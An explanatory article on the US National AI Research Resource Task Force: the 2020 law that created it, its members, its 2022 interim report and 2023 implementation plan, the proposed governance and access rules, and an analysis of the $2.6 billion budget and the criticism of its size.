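# The National AI Research Resource Task Force and Its 2023 Implementation Plan

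## What did Congress ask for in 2020, and who was appointed to answer?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force was a 12-member US federal advisory committee that worked from 2021 to 2023. Congress created it to study whether the country should build a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and to plan how to build it. The NAIRR would be a shared national service giving researchers and students computing power, data, training and support. The Task Force's joint leaders were the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research across the sciences, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The Task Force delivered an interim report in May 2022 and, in January 2023, an implementation plan that would cost about $2.6 billion over six years.

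In 2020, Congress ordered a plan for the NAIRR but neither authorized nor funded the resource itself. A federal program of this kind normally needs both an authorization, which lets it exist and may specify an amount for it, and an appropriation, which provides the money. Congress can pass the first without ever passing the second.

### The shortage

The case for a shared resource began with the cost of computing. By 2020 much of the leading work in AI involved training very large models, which ties up many processors for a long time. CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have been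 sevenfold.

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), pointed to the cost of computing in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. They also wrote that companies and government agencies held most of the large data collections, and they wanted researchers to have privacy-protected access to records such as those of Medicare and the Veterans Administration. Etchemendy told Axios in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that an academic at a Kansas college, for example, had no means of doing such work.

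Meena was an extreme case. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, put the computing for a leading-edge model lower in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That was still a lot for a university group, and many groups had no grant to cover it. In 2018 NSF put $165 million into core AI research but left another $185 million of highly rated proposals unfunded. The commission warned that the gap between "haves" in the private sector and "have nots" in academia would tilt the nation's research toward applied, market-driven work and weaken the training of students.

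The price of computing was well documented, but not how much research it had prevented. Etchemendy and Li did not count the projects that universities had dropped. Computing was also only one of the shortages on the commission's list. The commission wanted Congress to add about $1 billion to civilian AI research in a single year, and to provide only $25 million for the first year of a national research resource.

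### From a university campaign to the defense act

Three groups did different kinds of preparatory work. The earliest was the Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists. In 2018 and 2019 it brought together more than 100 researchers to write a 20-year roadmap for AI research, released in August 2019. Li helped organize the roadmap's workshops. In *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, a post on the Consortium's own blog, Wright (2021) wrote that the Consortium and its parent body gave "significant input" to the people drafting the National AI Initiative Act, the wider law that came to include the Task Force.

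The specific idea came from Stanford, where HAI began campaigning in 2019 for a "National Research Cloud", meaning computing and data that academics could reach over the network at an affordable price, and for a task force to design it. The presidents and provosts of 22 universities signed a joint letter to the president and Congress. Etchemendy and Li, who organized the letter, wrote in March 2020 that they had decided to hold it back because university leaders were busy with the pandemic. CSIS and the technology news site VentureBeat, in *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020), both reported that the universities had sent it, but the organizers' account is preferable because it is firsthand.

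NSCAI turned the idea into a draft bill, which accompanied its March 2020 report. The report cited Stanford's call as a similar proposal and recommended a task force led by NSF and OSTP. The final law kept the draft's definition of the resource almost word for word, but Congress dropped the requirement that the system be "cloud-based" and left the technology open. In a larger change, the bills kept the roadmap, which the commission had wanted within 180 days, but omitted the five-year pilot program that was to follow.

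On June 4, 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House as H.R. 7096, and Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced it in the Senate as S. 3890. Both bills had Democratic and Republican sponsors. Portman argued for the legislation partly by pointing to China, which he told MeriTalk was "focused on toppling the United States' leadership in AI". By the end of the month, more than 20 organizations had endorsed the idea, VentureBeat reported. They included Stanford, Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI, as well as Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which all sell computing or the chips for it.

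Writing later in The Hill, Stanford-affiliated backers of the resource described two groups of critics. Sceptics of the large technology companies feared that a research cloud would add to those companies' power, while free-market critics thought the government should simply rely on companies to give academics credits for commercial cloud services. The backers called both objections mistaken, but the first had some force, since a public program that rents commercial computing pays the firms whose dominance it is meant to offset. The Task Force had to work out, among other things, whether the resource would rent computing or build its own.

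Neither bill got its own vote. LegiScan's and ProPublica's bill histories, listed under the Act's title, show both stopping at referral to committee on June 4. The proposal became law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. The House Armed Services Committee put the Task Force proposal into its version in July 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud*. At the same stage, Representative Kendra Horn added a broader National AI Initiative, taken from a bill by the two leaders of the House science committee, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020).

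The two chambers' December compromise text included both measures, FedScoop reported in *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes*. President Trump vetoed the bill, but the House overrode the veto on December 28 and the Senate did so on January 1, 2021, by 81 votes to 13, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. Because these votes were on the entire defense bill, they are poor evidence of how many members cared about a research cloud.

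### What section 5106 required

The AI provisions of the defense act have their own title, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. They set up an AI coordinating office inside OSTP and a committee of federal agencies. The initiative expires after ten years, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act*. The Task Force provision is section 5106, which is now in the U.S. Code.

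Congress asked the Task Force whether it was feasible and advisable to establish and sustain a NAIRR, and how the country should do so. The wording leaves room for a "no" to the first question, but Congress required a full plan in any case.

Section 5106 defined the resource as a system that gives researchers and students across scientific fields access to computing, "co-located" with public data sets that are ready for AI use, in a research environment with educational tools and user support. Keeping the data where the processors are spares users from moving huge files and can let them compute on sensitive records that never leave the system. The CREATE AI Act, the bill that would establish the NAIRR in law, still used this definition when the House Science Committee (2026) took it up.

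The plan had to contain nine things:

1. goals for the resource, and metrics for success;
2. a plan for ownership and administration, naming a responsible agency or organization and a structure for oversight;
3. a model for setting strategy, making program decisions and allocating resources among users;
4. the capabilities that shared computing would need, from access control and expert data curation to a user portal;
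5. the barriers to using high-quality government data, with recommended solutions;
6. security requirements, and a framework for controlling access;
7. privacy, civil rights and civil liberties requirements;
8. a plan for sustaining the resource, through federal funding and private partnerships among other means;
9. agency roles and milestones.

No item expressly demands a cost estimate, though a plan for sustaining the resource could hardly do without one.

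Congress changed the June bills in several ways. It doubled the time allowed for both reports. It added civil rights to the seventh item, which had mentioned only privacy and civil liberties. It also added civil and disability rights organizations and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services to the list of those the Task Force had to consult. These changes did not give the Task Force power to build the resource, and Section 5106 does not specify an amount of funding. Members from outside government served without pay and could claim only travel expenses, and agencies lent the staff.

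### The members

Four of the 12 seats were for the federal agencies on the new interagency committee, four for universities and four for private organizations. All members had to be technical experts in AI or a related subject. The White House announced the names on June 10, 2021. The posts below come from that announcement, the White House account of the first meeting, and the NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023).

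| Seats | Member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Lynne Parker (co-chair until August 2022) | Director, National AI Initiative Office, OSTP |
| | Tess deBlanc-Knowles (co-chair from August 2022) | Senior policy advisor, National AI Initiative Office, OSTP |
| | Erwin Gianchandani (co-chair until October 2021) | Senior advisor for translation, innovation and partnerships, NSF |
| | Manish Parashar (co-chair from October 2021) | Director, Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, NSF |
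| | Frederick Streitz | Chief computational scientist, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy |
| | Elham Tabassi | Chief of staff of the Information Technology Laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Universities | Julia Lane | Professor, New York University |
| | Fei-Fei Li | Professor of computer science and co-director of HAI, Stanford University |
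| | Michael Norman | Professor, University of California, San Diego |
| | Dan Stanzione | Executive director, Texas Advanced Computing Center, University of Texas at Austin |
| Private organizations | Daniela Braga | Founder and chief executive, DefinedCrowd (later Defined.ai) |
| | Mark Dean | Retired; formerly IBM and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville |
| | Oren Etzioni | Chief executive, Allen Institute for AI |
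| | Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud's AI and industry solutions business |

Neither document sorts the members by group. Dean, who had worked in both industry and academia, must hold a private seat for each group to have four members.

Fourteen people appear because both co-chairs changed. The law gave the chairs to the directors of NSF and OSTP "or their designees", so when a designee left, the agency named another. Parashar replaced Gianchandani after three months, and deBlanc-Knowles replaced Parker after 13. Parashar had briefed the Task Force on models of ownership and governance that August, before he joined it.

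Several members had taken a position before joining the Task Force. Li had co-written the call for a research cloud, and Moore had served on NSCAI when it recommended the Task Force. Stanford, Google and Etzioni's institute had all endorsed the idea in June 2020, and Google and the Texas center were also plausible suppliers to any future NAIRR. A panel of technical AI experts was likely to have such ties, but they make the members' answer to the first question, that a NAIRR was both feasible and advisable, weak evidence that it was advisable. Their judgment on how to build one deserves more weight because they knew what such a system takes to run.

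### Eleven meetings and a late report

The Task Force held 11 public meetings. At the first, on July 28, 2021, members discussed what a NAIRR might look like and then heard lessons from federal trials of commercial cloud computing, including a National Institutes of Health program, the White House reported the next day. At later meetings, they heard from technology officers at historically Black universities, specialists in data and privacy, prospective users, and officials from Canada, France, Japan, Britain and Brazil. Members discussed the final report at one meeting without outside speakers, and voted on the interim and final texts at two others.

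The Task Force engaged 65 experts, by its own count, and asked the public for comment twice. The first request, on how to design a NAIRR, ran from July to October 2021 and drew 84 responses, from cloud companies and national laboratories as well as critics such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute. The second, on the interim report, ran in May and June 2022. The final report gives the number of responses as 23 in its text but 24 in its appendix, which lists 24 names, so 24 is the safer figure. The Task Force also held a public listening session that June, for which 74 people registered, 48 came and eight spoke. The organizers had scheduled two hours but closed the session after about 55 minutes.

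Both the appointments and the final report were late. The law gave the co-chairs 120 days to appoint members, until May 1, 2021, and the announcement came 40 days after that. (NSCAI's 180-day schedule would have had the whole roadmap finished by the end of that June.) The interim report was due within a year of the appointments, and the Task Force met that deadline in May 2022. The final report was due six months later, in November. Members voted on it on January 13, 2023, and the Task Force released it on January 24, about two months late. Under section 5106, the Task Force would end 90 days after it submitted the report. If it submitted the report on the day of release, its term ended on April 24, 2023, and its records passed to the National Archives.

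## What did the Task Force propose, and what changed between its two reports?

The NAIRR Task Force voted on its interim report on May 20, 2022. The report had 62 numbered recommendations but no budget or schedule, because members wanted to settle what a NAIRR should be before working out how to build one. The objective was to "strengthen and democratize" American AI research while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The four goals were to increase innovation, diversify the group of researchers, expand capacity, and advance trustworthy AI. The final plan kept the objective and all four goals.

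The basic design also stayed the same. The NAIRR would be federated, meaning that universities, national laboratories and cloud companies would keep their own computers and data but work together under common rules. Researchers would reach these resources through a single website, the portal. The Task Force wanted to use existing machines where it could, but it found many of them already at or near capacity. The country would therefore also have to buy new ones, in stages so that some of the equipment would always be recent.

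Members were less sure who should run the NAIRR. If a single agency ran it, responsibility would be clear, but that agency might neglect researchers whom other agencies support, and federal contracting rules would slow it down. The interim report discussed four alternatives: an office shared by several agencies, a university, a consortium, and a federally funded research and development center, which is an outside organization that does long-term work for the government. Members recommended an independent, non-governmental operator, which ruled out the interagency office, but they did not choose among the other three. They also left open whether the NAIRR would hold confidential data.

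Some of these questions lasted into the autumn. In September, members revisited data hosting, governance and launch capacity to confirm that they agreed, according to the White House's *Readout of the Ninth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource NAIRR Task Force* (2022). At the next meeting, on October 21, they were still discussing the host agency, the timetable and security, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022).

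### Who would be in charge

In the interim design, a Board of Governors representing federal agencies, universities and the private sector would have overseen the operator's executives. The final plan dropped the board and left oversight to a committee of federal agencies, so universities and companies kept only advisory seats. The NAIRR Task Force explained in a note, where it called the board a Board of Directors, that having both bodies might give the operator conflicting directions. That is a good reason to have one overseer, but it does not explain why only federal officials should serve on it.

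The Steering Committee is the remaining overseer. Its members would be senior officials, such as deputy or assistant secretaries, from agencies with a large stake in AI research, and the director of OSTP's National AI Initiative Office would chair it. The committee would approve the budget and operating plan, oversee the choice of operator, and decide which resources to bring in and from whom. The office would review the membership every three years, when agencies could join or leave.

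One agency would serve as the NAIRR's "administrative home". It would pay for the operator but would not set strategy or fund all the computing. The Task Force took this arrangement from "cooperative stewardship", a model the National Research Council described in 1999 for synchrotrons, neutron sources and high-field magnets, which scientists from many fields share. Under that model, one agency, the steward, builds and maintains the core of the facility. Partners, which can be other agencies, companies or private institutions, help plan and pay for the experimental stations around it.

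The analogy is imperfect because a synchrotron's steward pays for the central machine, without which the stations are useless. The NAIRR's host, in that role, would pay for a portal, staff and support services. The computing, by far the largest cost, would depend on separate appropriations to several agencies. If Congress funded the host but not the other agencies, the operator would have little computing to coordinate.

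The Task Force recommended NSF as host, but only "by majority opinion". It listed six attributes a host should have, including a suitable mission, administrative capacity, ties to AI researchers and a commitment to widening access, and judged that NSF had them. It particularly cited NSF's experience funding computing systems for researchers in every field. The final report does not give the vote, name the dissenters or identify the agency they preferred. The interim report had listed four agencies whose missions fitted the NAIRR: NSF, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The final report does not compare NSF with any of the other three. Because one co-chair came from NSF, a published comparison would have been especially useful.

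A Program Management Office inside the host agency would write the call for bids, manage the operator's contract and hire an outside evaluator. It would have 8 to 10 federal staff, some on loan from other agencies.

The operator, which the final plan calls the Operating Entity, would run the portal, write the rules for users, allocate computing time and provide support. The Task Force left the operator's form to the bidding, so it could be a new organization or a consortium of existing ones. The operator's leaders could give out 5 to 10 percent of the NAIRR's resources at their discretion, for instance in an emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic.

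The Task Force wanted at least 18 resource providers to supply the computing, data and training once the NAIRR was fully running. Agencies would hold a competition every two years, and winners would serve for up to six years. A provider that fell short would go on probation and, if it did not improve, lose its place. The interim report had called for a way to close down the entire NAIRR if it proved unsuccessful, but the final plan has no equivalent.

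Four bodies would advise the Operating Entity: a Science Advisory Board, a Technology Advisory Board, an Ethics Advisory Board and a User Committee. Each would have six to eight members on three-year terms and meet at least twice a year. The ethics board had the most delicate job, since it would judge whether users' work was ethical and handle complaints. Yet the Operating Entity would select its members, supply its staff and pass its reports on to the federal overseers. That is a weak position from which to criticize the operator. (The Task Force's own draft bill, printed in the same report, gives the final choice of members to the head of the Program Management Office.)

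The outside evaluator would report every year, where possible comparing results with what would have happened without a NAIRR, for example by tracking a similar research field that had no such resource. The evaluator would look first at operations, then at outcomes in years 4 to 6, and at wider effects in years 7 to 9. The Task Force's budget covered six years, so Congress would have to decide whether to renew the funding before the evaluator looked at wider effects.

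### The objection about cloud companies

In *Democratize AI?* (October 2021), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two institutes that study AI's effects on society, objected to the project itself. They argued that a shared resource would subsidize the technology giants that control the infrastructure instead of widening access, FedScoop reported. They urged the Task Force to pause until it had explored other ways of investing in AI research and had put controls in place.

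The NAIRR's Stanford-affiliated backers replied in The Hill that private companies already dominated AI research and that doing nothing would entrench them. A decade earlier, they wrote, new AI PhDs had been as likely to go into universities as into industry, but now they were twice as likely to choose industry. That shift shows that the imbalance was real, but not that a NAIRR would correct it.

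Task Force member Andrew Moore of Google Cloud favored a "multi-cloud" system for the resource, like NSF's CloudBank, according to FedScoop. CloudBank is a single portal to the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. IBM recommended a federated mix of cloud and other computing.

In its final plan, the Task Force cited CloudBank as a program to build on. It directed the Operating Entity to negotiate discounts with commercial clouds and offer them alongside machines at universities and national laboratories. The Task Force set no limit on the commercial share, leaving it to be determined by the competitions to select resource providers. A NAIRR built on this plan could therefore have either reduced or increased researchers' dependence on the large cloud companies, depending on which providers won.

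The Task Force did hear from the critics. Danah Boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke to it in December 2021, and members also consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now. But the Task Force did not pause its work, and its final report does not compare the NAIRR with other ways of investing in AI research.

### How a researcher would get access

The plan covers researchers, educators and students who are based in the United States and work or study at an American academic institution. For example, a plant biologist at a small state college who wants to train a model to recognize crop diseases would qualify. The plan also covers nonprofits, government agencies, and small businesses that have won federal research grants. Researchers at other companies could have limited access for work in the public interest.

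Stanford HAI (2022) supported the NAIRR but objected to the provision for small businesses, warning that commercial access at launch could cause regulatory and logistical problems and delay the opening. It cited the country's 31.7 million small businesses, but that figure overstates the likely demand. Only businesses with federal grants would qualify, and the institute put the main small-business research programs at 5,000 to 7,000 awards a year. The Task Force kept small businesses with federal grants in the plan.

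Under the agency track, if the biologist already had a federal grant, the funding agency could add NAIRR credits to it or award them separately. Each agency would decide who received its credits, up to a cap based on factors such as its support for AI research and its contributions to the NAIRR.

Without a grant, the biologist would apply to the Operating Entity through the peer-review track. A startup request would need only a simple form confirming eligibility and describing the project. The allocation would provide roughly $1,000 worth of computing and storage, which the Task Force thought suitable for a one-semester class. Staff would decide in less than two weeks, and the allocation would normally last a year, with the option to renew.

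A bigger project would need a full proposal describing the work, its existing funding and the computing required. Panels would meet every quarter and could accept or reject a proposal, cut the amount of computing, or send the applicant to a different machine. Because the computing needs of AI projects are very hard to estimate, users could ask for more later. They could also buy extra computing time if the NAIRR had any to spare, and the Operating Entity could use the income to expand capacity.

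The startup route is quick enough to help newcomers. People who already have funding and know how to write such proposals might still have an advantage with larger requests. The Task Force wanted particular attention paid to underserved communities but left the detailed selection rules to the Operating Entity.

The biologist would have to complete training in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before using the system, and again every year. The Operating Entity would list the project in a public registry, with its team, data, methods and expected results.

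### Sensitive data and safety

The interim report's recommendations on confidential data were all conditional. The final plan settled the matter by dividing the NAIRR into at least two zones. NAIRR-Open would prioritize ease of use, with a single sign-on, and would suit classrooms and ordinary research. NAIRR-Secure would be one or more protected computing environments for data such as health records and confidential government data. A specialized provider would run NAIRR-Secure and monitor its security.

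Access to sensitive data would follow the "Five Safes", a framework that originated in the United Kingdom:

- **Safe projects:** reviewers approve the research before it starts.
- **Safe people:** users sign security agreements and complete training, and the operator monitors their access.
- **Safe settings:** the work takes place in a controlled environment.
- **Safe data:** custodians protect the data against leaks and against attempts to identify individuals.
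- **Safe outputs:** technical and contractual controls govern what leaves the system, to prevent unauthorized disclosure.

A researcher admitted to the secure zone would still have to request restricted data from a federal statistical agency through the Standard Application Process, the government's common application for such data. The Task Force also proposed a working group with the statistical agencies to consider how AI researchers might analyze the agencies' data on a large scale, so the most contentious question about data remained undecided.

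The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology all commented on the design in 2021. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force acknowledged that privacy, civil liberties, safety and oversight were among the main concerns in the public responses. Its final report lists the people and groups who commented but does not answer their points, so it is hard to tell what difference the comments made.

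Under the final plan, the Operating Entity would quarantine data sets with legal, ethical or discriminatory problems and archive retired ones so that researchers could study their flaws. But the plan dropped one safeguard from the interim report, which would have required communities likely to be affected to review higher-risk data sets, even those with added privacy protections. Instead, the Operating Entity would write acceptance criteria that are stricter for riskier material.

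The AI company Anthropic, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several groups of academics responded to the interim report. The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses* (2023) notes that only the first ten pages of each response counted. The final plan lists AI safety among the fields that the NAIRR should help and gives the ethics board the task of advising on AI risks, but its criteria for screening proposals concern privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The main text sets no test for research that might produce a dangerous model, although the NAIRR was to include a machine able to train models with a trillion parameters. The draft bill adds safety to the matters for review but does not specify what reviewers should look for.

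### Four phases and a pilot

Congress would have to authorize and fund the NAIRR before work could begin, but the Task Force assumed that work would start as soon as it published the plan.

| Phase | Time from launch | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Months 0–12 | Agencies form the Steering Committee and Program Management Office, invite bids within six months, and choose the Operating Entity |
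| 2. Startup | From about month 12 | The Operating Entity hires staff, writes policies and builds the portal; agencies invite bids from resource providers, ideally by month 18 |
| 3. First operations | By month 21 | Researchers begin using existing machines, commercial clouds and open data; the secure zone may take longer |
| 4. Steady state | By the fourth year | The NAIRR reaches its target capacity and renews part of its equipment every two years |

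The final report gives three dates for the first operations: late in year 1, no later than 21 months after launch, and about two years in. These are roughly consistent if year 0, which is mentioned in the same passage as "late year 1", is the first 12 months. Month 21 then falls late in year 1, and "about two years" is a rounder figure for the same date.

The dates for full capacity are harder to reconcile. One passage puts full capacity near the end of year 2, but the first competition would supply only about a third of it. Later competitions of the same size would follow every other year, so the last third would arrive about four years after the first.

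Even if everything went to plan, most researchers would wait nearly two years for access. The Task Force therefore proposed an optional pilot. The Program Management Office would pay existing computing centers to take on more AI researchers and invite applications from across the field, possibly within the first year. This pilot would be shorter than the five-year one that Congress had left out in 2020, and would wind down once the full NAIRR was running in year 2. It would need temporary management quickly, but it could give researchers computing time before the Operating Entity had built anything.

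## How was the $2.6 billion estimated, and what would it have bought?

Most of the $2.6 billion in the Task Force's six-year budget would go to resource providers, and the rest to the Operating Entity and the outside evaluator.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total | Congress would give the money to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375M | $375M | $2.25B | Agencies that fund the providers |
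| Operating Entity | $70M | $60M | $370M | Host agency |
| Evaluation | $5M | $5M | $30M | Host agency |
| Total | $450M | $440M | $2.65B | |

The NAIRR Task Force rounded the total down to $2.6 billion. About 15 percent of that, $400 million, would go to the host agency, which could also use the money to staff the Program Management Office. The other 85 percent would go directly to the agencies that funded resource providers, and the host could be one of those agencies.

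In a normal year the Operating Entity would spend $60 million: $15 million on training and user support, $15 million on its own research and development, $15 million on governance and other costs, $10 million on the portal, and $5 million on data work. Setting up the portal and the data would add $10 million in the first year. The summary of the final report gives a range of $55 million to $65 million a year for the Operating Entity, which is lower than the range in the budget table. The Task Force started from a rule of thumb that running a complex computing system costs about 20 percent of the price of its resources each year. For $375 million of resources that would be $75 million, so the Operating Entity's budget was a little less than the rule suggests.

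### One agency's spending as a guide

The Task Force began with computing alone. It took one agency, which it did not name, and looked at that agency's investments in advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Researchers had asked for more computing than the agency could supply, so the Task Force raised the figure to what would have met demand, a little over $1 billion. About 19,000 people had used the machines, for some 2,300 projects:

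$1 billion ÷ 19,000 users ≈ $53,000 per user, or $53 million per 1,000 users

Those projects had about $6 billion in federal research funding. Measured that way, each $1 billion of research needed about $169 million of computing.

The Task Force adjusted for unmet demand using an "oversubscription" of about 125 percent, which could mean that researchers requested either 1.25 or 2.25 times the supply. The agency's actual spending would have been roughly $800 million in the first case and $450 million in the second. Either way, $53 million per 1,000 users is an estimate of what the agency should have spent to meet demand.

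To extend its estimate from one agency to the whole country, the Task Force assumed that every federally funded AI researcher in its target groups would use the NAIRR at least a little, and that the average user would need about as much computing as a typical user of advanced computing. It then added the cost of data, software and training, and allowed for rapid growth in the field. But it did not publish the number of users behind the budget, the added costs or the growth rate, so readers can follow the arithmetic up to $53 million per 1,000 users but cannot reproduce the step from there to $375 million a year.

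The missing number of users matters because it could fall anywhere in a wide range. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which did research for the Task Force, counted 404,858 researchers at US institutions who had published at least one AI-related work between 2016 and 2021. Only 14,619 of them had published five or more. At $53 million per 1,000 users, serving all of these researchers would cost about $21 billion, while serving only those with five or more publications would cost less than $800 million.

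All the budget figures are in 2022 dollars. The Task Force ignored inflation, which would make the money buy less, and falling prices for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, which would make it buy more.

### A new round every two years

Every two years, the agencies would hold a competition and commit $750 million to at least six resource providers. Three rounds would bring the NAIRR to its minimum of 18 providers, and each later round would replace roughly the oldest third.

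The $2.25 billion in the budget consists of three rounds of $750 million. FedScoop's *National AI Task Force seeks $2.6B from Congress for research and development* mistakenly described the $750 million as an additional request. To keep the NAIRR at full size after six years, Congress would have to pay for another round every two years.

The Task Force capped each award at $200 million, with about $90 million to buy equipment and $110 million to run it. It reasoned that a year of operations should cost no more than 20 percent of the purchase price. Six years of operations would then cost 120 percent of that price, which leaves about 45 percent of the award for the purchase. If every award followed this split, only about $1 billion of the $2.25 billion would buy equipment.

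Six awards at the cap would cost $1.2 billion, far more than a funding round could pay for. Three such awards would leave $150 million for the other three providers. The Task Force intended the largest awards for large computers and wanted lower caps on awards for data and services.

### What users would get

The plan measures capacity in quad-GPU node hours. One such hour is an hour on a computer with four GPUs. The NAIRR was to offer 48 million to 60 million of these hours when it opened and 140 million to 180 million at full size. These figures are presumably per year, since the Task Force counted large projects by the year.

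| | At opening | At full size |
|---|---|---|
| Node hours | 48–60 million | 140–180 million |
| If everyone gets 1,000 hours | 50,000 people | 150,000 people |
| If some hours go to very large projects | 25,000 people and up to 40 projects a year | 75,000 people and up to 120 projects a year |

An ordinary user's thousand node hours would equal about six weeks of nonstop use of one node. The very large projects would be on the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each would use about 625,000 node hours, as much as 625 ordinary users. Whoever allocated the computing would have to weigh serving many people against supporting a few big experiments.

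Training a very large model takes many processors working closely together, so many hours on small machines would not be enough. The Task Force therefore also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. This target was ambitious for a university machine in 2023, but it was not ahead of industry. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had both passed a trillion in 2021, although their designs used only part of the model for each input and so needed less computing than their size suggests.

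### The money and the capacity do not obviously match

The Task Force did not compare its cost per user with its capacity goal. Its own figures make the calculation simple:

$2.25 billion ÷ $53 million per 1,000 users ≈ 42,000 users

The goal at full size was 150,000, about three and a half times as many. The calculation is also generous, because it leaves nothing for data, software or training.

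The gap could be narrower because the 150,000 include students, many of whom would need far less than a typical supercomputer user. If 30,000 people each cost the full $53,000, they would use up $1.59 billion, leaving $5,500 for each of the other 120,000, about a tenth as much. That is plausible if most of the 120,000 are taking a class. It is harder to reconcile with an average of 1,000 node hours per person, although the Task Force did not publish how many hours the original 19,000 users had consumed.

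Cheaper hardware could do more. The $53 million reflects machines the agency paid for between 2016 and 2021, and the NAIRR would buy later ones. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow three and a half times in a little under four years. But the capacity goal is measured in hours, so this helps only if agencies use the savings to buy more processors. Buying faster, more expensive ones would give users more computing per hour but wouldn't add hours.

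The Task Force also wanted the NAIRR to gain capacity at no extra cost by bringing in existing machines and by letting companies and universities contribute resources in return for access. It did not estimate how much capacity this would add.

Three groups of providers would together cost $375 million a year, which works out at $2.50 for each of the 150 million node hours, or about 63 cents per GPU hour. That price has to cover equipment, electricity, staff, data and training. The budget may be enough for that many node hours, but the Task Force did not show how.

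The amount of computing the budget would buy depended heavily on how much of it came from commercial clouds. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), its policy director, Russell Wald, cited the institute's finding that federal machines in continuous use cost one-seventh as much as cloud credits. At that ratio, putting half the computing money into cloud credits would buy about 43 percent less computing than spending it all on federal machines. The saving depends on keeping the machines busy, and Wald accepted that the NAIRR might have to rely heavily on clouds at first. But he wanted the Task Force to be more specific about the mix, and the budget is hard to judge without that detail.

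### Small beside industry

The Task Force used GPT-3, then more than two years old, as a reference point. At $2.50 a node hour, a GPT-3-scale project on the NAIRR would cost about $1.6 million. City Journal's *NAIRR's Overreach and Opportunity* reports that by early 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had told Congress that leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and could cost billions by 2025. A $1 billion project would use more than two and a half years of the NAIRR's entire funding for resource providers.

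The NAIRR would need roughly 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously to deliver 140 million to 180 million node hours a year. By comparison, Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* noted that Meta alone planned to acquire 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by the end of 2024.

Company spending has since grown much further. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital investments in 2025, or more than $800 million a day. The NAIRR's six-year budget would cover about three days of that at most. These companies are building data centers for customers around the world, which the NAIRR was never meant to do. Still, no plausible increase in its budget would have let universities match them.

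A flat budget would also fall behind rising training costs. Henshall (2024), in *The U.S. Just Took a Crucial Step Toward Democratizing AI Access*, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that the cost of computing used to train AI systems roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, training costs would grow ninefold between one round of NAIRR awards and the next, while each round stayed at $750 million.

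### Arguments about the size of the budget

Most critics thought the money was too little, but they disagreed about the remedy. Neil Thompson, who directs a research project on computing at MIT, told Henshall that the NAIRR was an "incredibly important first step" but would not meet the demand for public-interest research. He wanted the government to keep investing. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had advised the Task Force, suggested also building new government supercomputers.

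City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued instead that the NAIRR could pay for only a few big projects a year and should concentrate on education. It put the NAIRR's funding at $430 million without stating a source. That figure is close to one year of the Task Force's budget and about three times the $140 million that Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024) gave for the NAIRR pilot.

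The magazine's better evidence is a 2023 survey of 410 AI researchers, in which 90 percent named knowledge, talent or skills as a severe limit on their work, compared with 52 percent for computing and 51 percent for data. The shares total far more than 100 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and a majority still chose computing. The survey is a good reason to spend more on training but a weaker reason to stop paying for research computing, since students also learn by running experiments.

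At a House science committee hearing in February 2024, Clark proposed a different remedy, which was to reserve part of the NAIRR for a small number of expensive projects each year and let a consortium choose them, according to McKenzie (2024) in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed and said that a similar consortium had worked well during the COVID-19 pandemic. This would let a few academic teams run projects too large for an equal share of hours, but it would leave less for tens of thousands of other users.

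Representative Zoe Lofgren said at the hearing that some people in industry, including at OpenAI, doubted that the government could provide enough computing for anyone outside the big companies to compete. She responded that the largest companies should not own the technology and that researchers and startups needed access too. Her argument supports having a NAIRR but does not establish how large it should be.

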